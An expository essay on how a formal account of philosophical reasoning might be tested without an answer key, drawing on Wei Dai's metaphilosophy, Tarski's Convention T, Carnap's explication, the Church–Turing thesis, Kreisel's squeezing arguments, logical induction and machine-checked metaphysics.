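# How to Test a Formal Account of Philosophical Reasoning

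## What a formal account of philosophical reasoning is, and why it has no answer key

Philosophical reasoning is the kind of thinking people use on questions such as what makes an act wrong, what counts as knowledge, or whether time really passes. Philosophers propose definitions and principles, test them on real and imagined cases, look for objections and revise. They do this with some skill but mostly without written rules. A formal account of philosophical reasoning is an attempt to state the rules as a definition, model or algorithm precise enough that anyone can derive or compute its answer to a philosophical question. Mathematicians have done something like this for proof, using axioms and rules of inference that fix which steps are allowed, and probability theory formalizes a good part of learning from evidence, but nobody has done it for philosophy as a whole.

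A toy account of when lying is wrong shows how precise a formal account must be. It starts with three considered judgments, meaning verdicts that people give with care, relevant knowledge and no obvious source of bias: you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding; you may not lie to a friend to escape a dull dinner; and you may not lie in court, even to convict someone who is guilty. It then compares two principles, "never lie" and "lie whenever lying does more good than harm", and accepts the one that conflicts with fewer judgments. "Never lie" conflicts with one, the murderer case. The other principle conflicts with two, assuming that the dinner excuse and the false testimony each do slightly more good than harm. So the account accepts "never lie". But if the murderer case counts three times as much as the others, because people feel surer of it, "never lie" loses by three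 to two and the account accepts the other principle. Both versions are formal accounts that run without error, yet they disagree, and neither contains anything that would show which weighting is right.

### Why anyone wants one

The most insistent advocate of the project is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes his worry that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, could act on wrong philosophical ideas and waste an astronomical share of what the future might hold. Such an AI would need a view on what is valuable, which beings matter morally and how to make decisions, and these are open questions. His earlier post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) sets out three options for the AI's builders. They could solve the problems themselves and code in the answers, but they would have to foresee every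 philosophical problem the system will ever meet. They could make the system consult the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding what philosophers do. Dai called this the black-box approach and thought it risky, because it is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. Or they could understand philosophy well enough to specify "doing philosophy" as an algorithm. He thought this white-box approach might be the most promising but was not optimistic about it, because he saw no progress and no clear hints about how to proceed.

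Another reason to want such an account, unrelated to AI, is that philosophy is slow. Some of its problems remain unsolved after centuries of work, and a person who spends a lifetime on one has little chance of reaching justified confidence in an answer. Philosophers have sometimes got around this by working on methods instead of individual problems. The philosophy of science developed alongside the sciences, logic applies to all of mathematics, and decision theory applies to decisions in general. Dai sees a theory of philosophical reasoning as the next step of this kind. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes moving from science to probability to decision theory, then asking where decision theory comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and he could find no comparable theory of that.

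### Proposing, evaluating, and changing one's mind about how to do both

Dai offers a rough model of what such a theory would have to capture. A reasoner proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments from an implicit distribution, so some come to mind easily and others hardly ever. The reasoner also evaluates the ideas already proposed. Past ideas and arguments update a hidden state, which changes how the reasoner proposes and evaluates later ones. In the lying example, somebody thinks of the murderer at the door, judges that the case refutes "never lie", and becomes a little more suspicious of absolute rules in general. That suspicion may never appear in anything the person writes, but it will still affect which objections occur to them later.

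The evaluating step looks easiest to copy. An engineer could train a system to score arguments as good philosophers do, then search for the arguments with the highest scores. Dai objects that this leaves out the proposing and the hidden state, so nobody can be confident that it won't end in disaster. He thought machine learning would find both very hard or impossible to capture, because there is too little training data for the proposing and nobody can observe the hidden state. His point about the proposing looks weaker than it did in 2019, now that language models can write philosophical arguments on request. His point about the hidden state still stands, and it matters a great deal for testing. Two accounts could give the same verdict on every argument tested today and differ only in how each argument changes their hidden state. Their verdicts would then diverge over a long inquiry, and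 comparing their present verdicts would not reveal this in advance.

### A machine that never signals that it has finished

Dai's other comparison comes from computer science. In the textbook picture, a program solves a problem by printing an answer and halting, and once it halts, you know the answer is final. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber studied the General Turing Machine, which can change what it has already printed and need never halt. He calls a yes-or-no problem "weakly decidable" if some machine of this kind (or a slightly stricter one) gives an answer that may be wrong at first but, after finitely many steps, is right and stays right.

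His simplest example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can solve it for every case, but a machine that may revise its output can do so easily. The machine prints 0, for "does not halt", and runs the given program step by step. If the program ever halts, the machine changes the 0 to a 1.

If the program halts at step five million, the display is wrong until then and right afterward. If the program never halts, the 0 is right from the start. Either way the machine ends up with the correct answer, but someone who sees a 0 after a million steps can't tell whether the program will ever halt.

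The machine eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no computable limit on how long that takes. If a computable rule gave, for each program, a number of steps after which a 0 can be trusted, you could run the machine for that long, read the display and stop. This procedure would always terminate with the right answer, so it would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

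In this example, only a 1 is final. Schmidhuber gives another procedure that may change its 0 to a 1 and then back, so a 1 is provisional too. He also proves the stronger result that no machine of this revisable kind can decide, for every program, whether the program's output will ever settle. Suppose such a machine, U, existed. We could then build a second machine, T, that reads a program and repeatedly checks U's current answer on whether that program will settle when given its own code as input. T does the opposite: it flips its output back and forth while U's answer is "settles" and holds its output still while U's answer is "never settles". When T is given its own code, there are two cases. If T's output settles, U must eventually stick with "settles", which makes T flip its output for ever. If T's output never settles, U must eventually stick with "never settles", which makes T hold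 its output still. Both cases are contradictions, so U cannot exist.

Dai thinks philosophy looks a lot like this sort of machine, because people keep adjusting their views in response to new arguments and nothing ever indicates that the current view is the last one. This is only an analogy. Schmidhuber's results are about whole classes of programs, many individual programs settle in ways anyone can see, and nobody has shown that philosophy converges at all. But the analogy makes precise an idea that William James had already stated plainly in *The Will To Believe* (1897). James distinguished those who hold that we can know the truth and also know when we have it from those, himself included, who hold that "although we may attain it, we cannot infallibly know when". He added that the followers of each philosophical system in turn had been convinced that it had reached a secure foundation.

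### How people check a proof, an experiment and a philosophical claim

A mathematician who doubts a theorem can check its proof line by line. A referee may find a gap and the author may repair it, which can add a couple of rounds of objection and reply, but Dai is right that a proof can in principle end any mathematical debate. He compares this to the problems computer scientists call NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. In philosophy, he suspects that no fixed number of rounds is enough. An argument is good if it survives every objection, an objection is good if no reply defeats it, and so on. Chess has the same structure, because to confirm that a move is best you have to consider every answer to it, which is about as much work as finding the move.

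A physicist tests a theory by deriving a prediction from it and taking a measurement. The measurement may be faulty, and a failed prediction may not refute the theory, but the instrument's reading doesn't depend on which theory the physicist prefers.

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half and "thirders" one third. If someone ran this experiment a thousand times, there would be about 500 heads and 500 tails. That makes about 1,500 wakings, of which about 500, or a third, would follow heads. Both camps accept these numbers. They disagree over whether her confidence should match the share of tosses that land heads or the share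 of wakings that follow heads, and more runs would give no evidence either way.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls the answers to philosophical questions "generally unverifiable" but also claims to know that the thirders are right about the Sleeping Beauty problem. These claims are consistent because, as the blogger argues, people know many things they cannot directly verify, for example that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe.

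An answer key here is a set of answers known to be correct independently of the account under test. Suppose a thirder about the Sleeping Beauty problem builds an account that yields one third. If the only ground for marking that answer correct is the reasoning that went into the account, the mark gives no further evidence that the account is right. Independent answers are scarce because philosophy, as Dai characterises it, is what people do with questions for which they have no other established method. Once people have a method that settles a question, they tend to reclassify it as part of another field.

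### Matching how people reason and matching how they should

An account can be correct in two senses. It is descriptively correct if it matches how people, or good philosophers, do reason. It is normatively correct if it matches how one ought to reason, so that following it tends to yield right answers. Dai doesn't separate the two in a reply to a commenter, where he hopes to understand "what we're really doing (or what we should be doing)" in philosophy. This is a serious problem because evidence that an account matches how people reason can be worthless as evidence that they ought to reason that way.

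The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s held that a statement has factual meaning only if some observation could bear on it. Bentham's Bulldog cites this as a view that serious philosophers once held and that philosophers today plausibly know to be false. Someone in 1935 could have turned it into a formal account, an algorithm that looks for an answer to each question in the definitions of the words, then looks for an observation that would decide the matter, and returns "meaningless" if it finds neither. This might have been an excellent description of how the positivists handled questions about God or the nature of being. A tester who picked them as the good philosophers of the day and scored the algorithm by its agreement with them would have given it high marks, but philosophers today would consider many of its answers wrong. One reason philosophers gave up the positivists' principle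 is that it fails its own test, since it isn't a definition and no observation bears on it. Today's philosophers could also be wrong, so a tester who relies on agreement with them could make the same mistake.

Some people doubt that the normative sense has any content. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. The commenter also suggested that abstract thought goes astray without regular feedback from the world, of the kind that building a company provides. Dai replied that the first suggestion was definitely possible and that he wished more people studied it. In response to the second, he asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. If there is no right way to do philosophy, a tester can still ask whether an account describes good philosophers accurately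 or whether people find it useful, but not whether it leads to the truth.

### Accounts that exist, and why a language model is not one

Existing accounts are partial. Models of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other, compute which adjustments to make and when to stop. Theories of reasoning under logical uncertainty assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that nobody has had time to prove or refute. Programs that weigh explanatory coherence represent hypotheses and evidence as points in a network and accept the most coherent set. All of them start from statements that somebody has supplied or that a fixed language already contains. In terms of Dai's model, they are mostly theories of evaluation and don't explain how new ideas are proposed.

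A trained language model, by contrast, does propose ideas. It will write an essay on Sleeping Beauty, raise objections and answer them. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students, though this is one reader's impression. Such a model is even precise in a sense, since its numerical weights and the prompt fix the probability of every reply. But its developers specified a training procedure, not a method for working through philosophical questions, and nobody can read such a method off from the weights. The model belongs with Dai's black boxes because it contains no stated claim about how one should reason that could be true or false. Language models' scores on philosophical tasks therefore measure the models, not a formal account of reasoning, but designers of formal accounts can use them as a worked example of how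 a test behaves.

Without an answer key, a tester has to collect indirect evidence. Before looking at any verdict, she can check whether the formal definition captures the idea its designers had in mind. She can apply the account to a question as it stood before philosophers settled it and see whether it produces the resolution they now accept. She can compare its verdicts and its ratings of arguments with those of experts who have had time to reflect. She can check whether it is consistent and stable, and whether it selects itself when used to choose a method. She can try it on puzzles too new to have an accepted answer, or run the same method in fields that have checkable answers. She can also combine the results, though Dai and one of his commenters disagreed about the value of doing so.

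## Checking the formal definition before its verdicts

A formal account can be wrong before anyone uses it to answer a philosophical question. Its definition may contradict itself, or it may be coherent but define something other than what its designers meant. Logicians ran into both faults in the twentieth century when they tried to define truth, computation and valid inference. The checks they developed don't require known answers, so a logician can reject a definition of truth without knowing which sentences are true.

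### Conditions stated before the definition

Before defining truth, Alfred Tarski listed the conditions a definition must meet. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, starts from the statement that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. Replacing "snow is white" on both sides with any other sentence of the language gives another statement of the same pattern. Tarski counted a definition as adequate if every statement of this pattern follows from it, a requirement he called Convention T. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski's Convention T*, point out that it has another clause, which in effect requires a proof that only sentences are true. Tarski also required the definition to be formally correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, this means that the word "true" may not occur in the part that does the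 defining.

These conditions rule out many definitions. Suppose someone defines a true sentence as one that most people accept. Convention T requires the definition to imply that "the Earth moves" is true if and only if the Earth moves. It doesn't, because most people could be wrong about whether the Earth moves. You can see this without knowing any astronomy. The convention also determines which sentences count as true. If two definitions both satisfy it, each makes "the Earth moves" true exactly when the Earth moves, so they agree about that sentence, and the same goes for every other sentence in the language.

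Tarski's conditions also showed that some definitions are impossible. Let *s* be the sentence "*s* is not true". The pattern then gives "*s* is true if and only if *s* is not true", which is a contradiction. Tarski concluded that if a language has the usual logic and can talk about the truth of its own sentences, nobody can adequately define truth for it within that language. The definition has to be in a richer language.

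A definition can pass all these checks and still be useless. For a language with only two sentences, "snow is white" and "grass is red", you could define a sentence as true if it is "snow is white" and snow is white, or if it is "grass is red" and grass is red. This definition meets Convention T but explains nothing about truth in general. Tarski gave a trivial definition of this kind for a finite language.

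Stating the conditions in the right words is also hard. Tarski had heard of a survey in which only 15% of people agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. He gives no sample size, so the figures are weak evidence, but they fit his view that people may reject a philosopher's general formula while accepting each of its instances. If he is right, a tester should write the conditions as instances. Tarski also doubted that one conception of truth could be "the right" one, and said he wouldn't mind calling his own "frue" if a congress of truth theorists voted to reserve "true" for another.

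### Carnap's requirements on a replacement

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, built this attitude into a method. He called it explication: replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The replacement doesn't have to match the old concept everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists what he looked for:

- *Exactness*: the new concept should belong to a clear and precise language.
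- *Similarity*: it should preserve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose in hand.
- *Fruitfulness*: it should help people formulate laws and connect the subject with theories that already work.
- *Simplicity*: among replacements that do equally well on the rest, the simplest wins.

All of these are matters of degree, and they can conflict. People used to count whales as fish. Biologists reclassified them because the new concept of fish was more useful for research, though it was less similar to the old one.

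Carnap's work on "confirmation", the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it, shows what the method can catch. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that a few apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. For example, a strip of litmus paper turning red supports the claim "the paper turned red and Napoleon disliked cheese", since that establishes half of the claim. If whatever supports a claim also supports everything that follows from it, then the litmus paper supports the view that Napoleon disliked cheese.

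Carnap responded by distinguishing two kinds of confirmation. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H *absolutely* if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is above some threshold. It confirms H *incrementally* if it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose the paper had a 50% chance of turning red, and there is an unrelated 10% chance that Napoleon disliked cheese. Seeing the red paper incrementally confirms the joint claim by raising its probability from 5% to 10%. But the rule about consequences holds only for absolute confirmation, and at 10% the joint claim is still far from likely. The argument switches from the incremental sense of "supports" to the absolute one. An account of philosophical reasoning would need its own definition of "this argument supports this conclusion", and its designers could make the same mistake.

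The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that the original problem was often a product of loose language and deserved to disappear. Either way, Carnap's requirements can't show that a formal account is correct, because on his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no replacement is "correct", only better or worse for a purpose. So when an account departs from what philosophers think, its designer can always compare the departure to biologists' decision to stop classing whales as fish. Biologists could support that decision with the research the new concept made possible. For a theory of philosophical reasoning, the research would be more philosophy, and people would have to judge its quality by some other means.

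### Different definitions that pick out the same thing

In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to prove that no step-by-step method could solve certain problems, so they needed an exact definition of "method". They came up with several. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) recounts part of the history of one, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a notation in which computing means substituting an argument into a function. Church had almost concluded that it couldn't express "subtract one" when Stephen Kleene found a way in 1932. After that, every calculable function they tried turned out to be definable in the lambda calculus, and Church began to wonder whether it could define them all.

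Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In 1934 he presented another definition, the general recursive functions, whose values are derived from systems of equations. He wasn't convinced that this covered everything either. Church and Kleene then proved that the two definitions pick out exactly the same functions. In 1936 Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and showed that they compute exactly the lambda-definable functions. Emil Post ended a paper of the same year by correctly predicting that his own definition would also turn out to be equivalent.

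Logicians took this agreement among the definitions as evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could calculate by following a fixed method. If each definition had left something out, they would all have had to leave out the same functions, which is unlikely when one starts from substitution, another from equations and another from a machine with a tape. Post's prediction could also have failed. By 1946 Gödel himself praised Turing's concept for not depending on the formalism chosen.

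Agreement of this kind can mislead, though. The value of a primitive recursive function at each number comes from its value at the number before, by a rule built from simpler functions of the same kind. These functions include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly everything else that anyone calculates in ordinary arithmetic. Programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before beginning it compute exactly the same functions. So two different-looking definitions agree here too, but the class they define leaves out some functions that anybody can calculate. For example, given a list of the primitive recursive functions of one number, we can define a new function whose value at *n* is one more than the value of the *n*th function at *n*. Anybody can calculate this function for each *n*, but it differs from every function on the list.

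This trick doesn't work against Turing's class. It would need a complete list of the machines that always return an answer, and no computable procedure can produce one, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. So the Church–Turing case has more in its favour than the agreement itself. When people reach the same class of functions by different routes, their agreement shows that the class is a natural one, but it takes further argument to show that it is the class they were looking for.

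### Squeezing an informal concept between two exact ones

The logician Georg Kreisel found an argument of the further kind for logical validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces it to his 1967 paper "Informal rigour and completeness proofs". In *Squeezing arguments*, Peter Smith (2010) sets out its general form. He starts with an informal concept and looks for one exact condition that is clearly sufficient for it and another that is clearly necessary. These usually leave a gap. Any man over seven feet is tall and any tall man is over five feet, but most men are between those heights. If a theorem shows that everything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, then the informal concept and both conditions apply to exactly the same things.

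Kreisel's informal concept is validity in virtue of form. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things exist and whatever its names and predicates stand for. This explanation is loose because it doesn't specify which collections of things count or how large they may be. Kreisel's argument concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and has three steps.

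1. *If an argument has a proof in a standard system of rules, it is valid.* Each rule preserves truth under any interpretation, so a chain of rules does too.
2. *If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers.* A counterexample is an interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Consider "everyone loves someone, so there is someone whom everyone loves". Let "everyone" range over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let "loves" mean "is less than". Every number is less than some number, but no number is such that every number is less than it. So the argument isn't valid. However vague the idea of an interpretation may be, interpretations like this one are certainly allowed.
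3. *If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a proof.* This is a theorem, a corollary of the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

Together they show that a first-order argument has a proof exactly when it is valid, and is valid exactly when it has no counterexample in the natural numbers. So it makes no difference whether validity takes account of enormous infinite collections, since any first-order argument that fails in one of them also fails in the natural numbers.

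Not all of Kreisel's premises are mathematical. In a 2016 exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, observed that we still have to affirm, without a theorem to prove it, that the informal concept lies between the two exact ones. Smith adds a more serious restriction. He thinks the argument works only on a concept that people have already tidied up. If water is necessarily H₂O, "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" can't have a true premise and a false conclusion, but everyday intuition gives no firm answer on whether it is valid. Nor does intuition settle whether everything follows from a contradiction, as classical logic allows and relevance logicians deny. Anyone making a squeezing argument must first choose the notion of validity in virtue of form, which settles both questions,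 but they could reasonably have chosen another notion. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* goes further and argues that such arguments fail to capture any single informal notion of validity.

Smith has also defended a squeezing argument for the Church–Turing thesis, which he admits in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) is "very much the minority line". He thinks the informal concept needs sharpening first here too, from a loose idea of what some person or machine might compute to the idea of calculating with symbols by fixed small steps.

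### One criterion from which many properties follow

Logical induction is a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, meaning that it assigns probabilities to statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. It is close to what an account of philosophical reasoning would need, because philosophers are also unsure about things that more thought might settle. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues listed things such a reasoner should do. They formalized the twelfth item as a single criterion, proved that precise versions of items two to eleven follow from that criterion, and gave an algorithm that meets it.

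The criterion treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. On each day *n* the reasoner offers to buy or sell, at a price between 0 and 1 dollar, shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share in a true sentence is worth a dollar and a share in a false one is worth nothing. Meanwhile a "deductive process", D, proves more and more theorems, and Dₙ is the set it has proved by day *n*. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling, and it counts as efficiently computable if a program can work out each day's trades reasonably quickly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter companion paper, explains what it takes to exploit the market: the possible value of the trader's holdings must grow without limit, while its possible losses stay within some limit. In outline:

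> The prices P₁, P₂, P₃, … meet the criterion relative to D if there is no efficiently computable trader T for which the set of values { V(T, n, W) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ } is bounded below and unbounded above.

Here W is any way of assigning truth and falsehood to sentences that fits what D has proved so far, and V(T, n, W) is the value of T's holdings on day *n* if W is correct.

A simple case shows how a desirable property drops out. Suppose the price of some sentence kept swinging forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Its profits would grow without limit, so the criterion forbids the swings, and the price of every sentence must settle down. The other proofs also work by showing that a reasoner without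 the property would lose money. They yield, among others, these results:

- In the limit the prices behave like probabilities, so a sentence never costs more than something it implies.
- If a quickly computable procedure lists theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high prices, often long before D has proved them.
- If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give about 10% to the claim that a given distant digit is a 7.
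- The reasoner learns what its own current prices are.
- The reasoner learns to trust its future prices. Roughly, if *f*(*n*) is a later day, then for large *n* Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) is at least about p, so that on the supposition that it will later give φₙ more than 80%, it now gives φₙ at least about 80%.

The last of these is the self-trust result, in which the reasoner defers to what it will think after more work. If it repeatedly failed to do so, a trader could profit from the gap between today's price and the later one. This is a modest kind of trust, and the result doesn't establish that the reasoner would prefer its method to a rival one.

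The theory's unity is some evidence for it, because a criterion patched together to satisfy one item on the list would be unlikely to satisfy ten others. But the same people wrote the list and searched for the criterion, so the list should be one that other people would accept.

The results are also asymptotic: they concern what happens as *n* grows without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. If its first million days of prices were replaced with junk, such as 99 cents for "1 + 1 = 3", it would still meet the criterion, because a trader can win only a finite amount from finitely many days. So the theorems do not constrain what an inductor believes on any particular day, or how it answers a question that comes up only once. They would not guarantee anything about the answer an inductor gave today to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In this respect an inductor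 resembles Schmidhuber's revisable machines, which are eventually right, with nothing to indicate when.

### Contradictions found by machine

Once somebody has translated a philosophical theory into a language that a theorem prover accepts, a computer can search it for contradictions that people miss. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019) explains how to do this for theories about possibility and necessity. The translator represents a proposition as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each possible world, and "necessarily p" becomes "p is true in every world that is possible from here". The prover can then use ordinary higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all things. Simpler provers had already found an error in a published exercise about Plato's Forms and shown that one of the three premises in a reconstruction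 of Anselm's argument for the existence of God was enough to prove the conclusion.

The best-known discovery concerns another argument for the existence of God, which Gödel wrote down in 1970. He meant to prove that a being with every "positive" property necessarily exists. Logicians studied and amended the argument for decades. Then, in 2013, a prover called LEO-II found that the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript contradict each other, a result that Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo set out in a paper of 2016. The contradiction needs three of the axioms:

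- of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive;
- whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive;
- necessary existence is positive.

It also needs two definitions. An *essence* of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has *necessary existence* if each of its essences has an instance in every possible world. The derivation goes like this.

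1. Every positive property could have an instance. Suppose a positive property couldn't. Nothing could then have it while lacking some other property, so it would imply every property, including its own negation. The negation would therefore be positive too, which the first axiom forbids.
2. Necessary existence is positive, so in some possible world there is a thing, *x*, that has it.
3. Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing could have it, so it implies every property, including all the properties of *x*. By Gödel's definition it is an essence of *x*.
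4. Since *x* has necessary existence, each of its essences has an instance in every possible world. So something is different from itself, which is impossible.

The definition of essence is at fault because it doesn't require a thing to have its own essence. Dana Scott's version of the argument adds that requirement, and step 3 then fails because *x* isn't different from itself.

The other discovery concerns Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, in which an abstract object can *encode* a property without having it. For example, Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective, but as a fictional character he isn't one. In the theory, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting that condition.

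This leads to a contradiction if there is a property K, "encoding some property that one doesn't have". Let *a* be the abstract object that encodes K and nothing else. If *a* has K, it encodes some property it lacks, and since K is the only property it encodes, *a* lacks K. If *a* lacks K, it encodes a property it lacks, so it has K. Philosophers knew about this paradox, and Zalta's rules blocked it by forbidding properties built from claims about encoding.

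When Daniel Kirchner encoded the theory in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, it emerged that the rules left a way round the block. In outline, it uses descriptions of the form "the thing that…":

1. Take a property that everything has, such as being red or not red.
2. For any *x*, form the description "the thing that is identical to *x* and encodes some property it doesn't have". It picks out *x* if *x* encodes a property it lacks, and otherwise it picks out nothing.
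3. Now form the claim that the thing so described is red or not red. The theory counts such a claim as false when the description picks out nothing. So the claim is true of *x* exactly when *x* encodes a property it lacks.
4. The talk of encoding is now inside a description, where the rules didn't look for it, so they allowed the claim to define a property. That property is K, and the contradiction follows as before.

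The problem came from combining two useful devices, one for building properties and one for describing things, that had seemed safe together. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (2017) reports that researchers then used the Isabelle version to test possible repairs.

Programs can also show that a set of axioms is consistent. Isabelle includes a tool called Nitpick that looks for a model, a small imaginary world in which all the axioms are true, and if it finds one, the axioms are consistent. *Many Logics, One Methodology (2026)* uses it this way to check a formal development as it goes along. Consistent axioms can still be wrong. Scott's version of Gödel's argument passes this test, but it implies modal collapse, which means that every truth is necessary and nothing could have been otherwise. Most philosophers find this unacceptable, and logicians are still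 working on ways to avoid it, most recently in *Demodalising Gödel's God? (2026)*.

The machine may also have checked the wrong thing. Kirchner and colleagues warn that a translation can produce "artifactual" theorems, which hold in the model the translator chose but don't follow from the original theory. To avoid these, they derive the theory's axioms inside the translation and then reason from those alone.

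### Which checks could work for philosophical reasoning as a whole

Kreisel's method looks the least promising. It needs one condition that is clearly sufficient for good philosophical reasoning and another that is clearly necessary. Logical proof isn't sufficient, because "God exists, therefore God exists" has an impeccable proof and nobody thinks it is a good argument. Also requiring premises that everyone accepts would help, but very little philosophy would qualify. Consistency might serve as the necessary condition, though some philosophers reject even that. Almost everything philosophers argue about falls between these two conditions, and there is no completeness theorem to close the gap. The method might still work for narrower kinds of reasoning. *Prawitz's semantics and Walton's argument schemes* applies Kreisel's general approach, moving back and forth between formal and intuitive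 ideas, to everyday patterns of argument that support a conclusion without proving it, though this is still some way from a squeezing argument.

Convention T doesn't transfer well either. Tarski could produce a test case from any sentence without knowing whether the sentence was true, because he wanted to define truth, not to find out which sentences are true. A formal account of philosophical reasoning has to produce answers. The matching requirement would be that it answers "lying is always wrong" if and only if lying is always wrong, and to check that you would already need to know whether lying is always wrong. Testers can state weaker conditions in advance, for example that the account should give the same answer to two wordings of the same question, but an account could meet these and still be wrong about everything.

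Logical induction has a similar gap. Its traders make money because D eventually proves some sentences and refutes others. If D never settles whether lying is always wrong, a bet that the sentence is overpriced never pays out, and the criterion doesn't single out one price for it. The criterion still requires the reasoner to be coherent and to learn from whatever D does settle. To apply it to philosophy, somebody would have to say what D is, and that seems to me most of the original problem.

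Agreement between independent definitions could in principle be used as a test in philosophy unchanged, since it needs no boundary fixed beforehand. At present there is nothing to compare, because the existing accounts cover different parts of the subject. Disagreement should be expected at first, since the two versions of the toy account of lying disagree even though they differ in only one weight. If accounts built from different starting points did come to agree on question after question, that would be striking. But they could still agree on something too narrow, as the example of the primitive recursive functions shows, and a shared philosophical education among their designers is an obvious way this could happen.

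Carnap's requirements apply to any account, but only to rank it against others for some purpose. The remaining test, searching for contradictions, requires no agreement about philosophy, only an account that someone can write out in a formal language. It can rule out an account entirely, as it did Gödel's axioms, even if the person who wrote it suspected nothing. But an account may still be badly wrong when the search finds no contradiction, since "always lie" is as consistent a rule as "never lie".

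## Reproducing resolutions that philosophers already accept

To reject a consistent but bad account, a tester needs answers she has independent reason to trust. She can find some in questions that philosophers used to argue about but hardly any of them dispute now. In a historical test, she gives the account only what people knew before philosophers settled such a question and checks whether it reaches the resolution they now accept. Weather forecasters similarly test a new model by running it on measurements from the days before an old storm and checking whether it predicts the storm.

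The test has five steps.

1. Choose the questions before seeing how the account handles any of them.
2. Pick a date for each question, earlier than its resolution, and list the arguments, examples and facts that people had by then.
3. Hide the outcome from the account and, as far as possible, from whoever prepares its input.
4. Run the account and record its answer.
5. Count how often it reaches the accepted answer, and do the same for rival accounts and for trivial rules such as "reject every proposed theory".

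Step 2 is harder than it looks. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief, meaning a true belief you have good reason to hold. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers think he doesn't know it.

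If a tester includes this story in the input, the account only has to show that it refutes the definition. If the input stops at 1962, the account has to generate such a story, which tests what Dai called proposing as well as evaluating. Even 1962 may be too late, because in 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who gets the right time by looking at a stopped clock, and with a small change his example also refutes the definition.

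### Laws recovered from prepared data

The nearest precedents come from the study of science. From the late 1970s Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others wrote a series of programs called BACON, which were meant to find scientific laws in tables of data. One of their successes was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). The first version worked on three imaginary planets:

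| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

The program looks for a combination that stays constant. D and P rise together, so it divides one by the other. D/P falls while D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

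Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that the programmers admitted contriving these figures to fit the law exactly. A later version used figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn and tolerated some error, but a person had picked the two relevant quantities out of everything known about planets. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which fourteen people received data equivalent to Kepler's without knowing that it concerned planets. Four of them found the law and a fifth came very close. Their search methods resembled BACON's, which is some evidence that the program describes how people look for formulas. The experiment also suggests that finding the formula is not the hardest part once someone has supplied the two relevant quantities.

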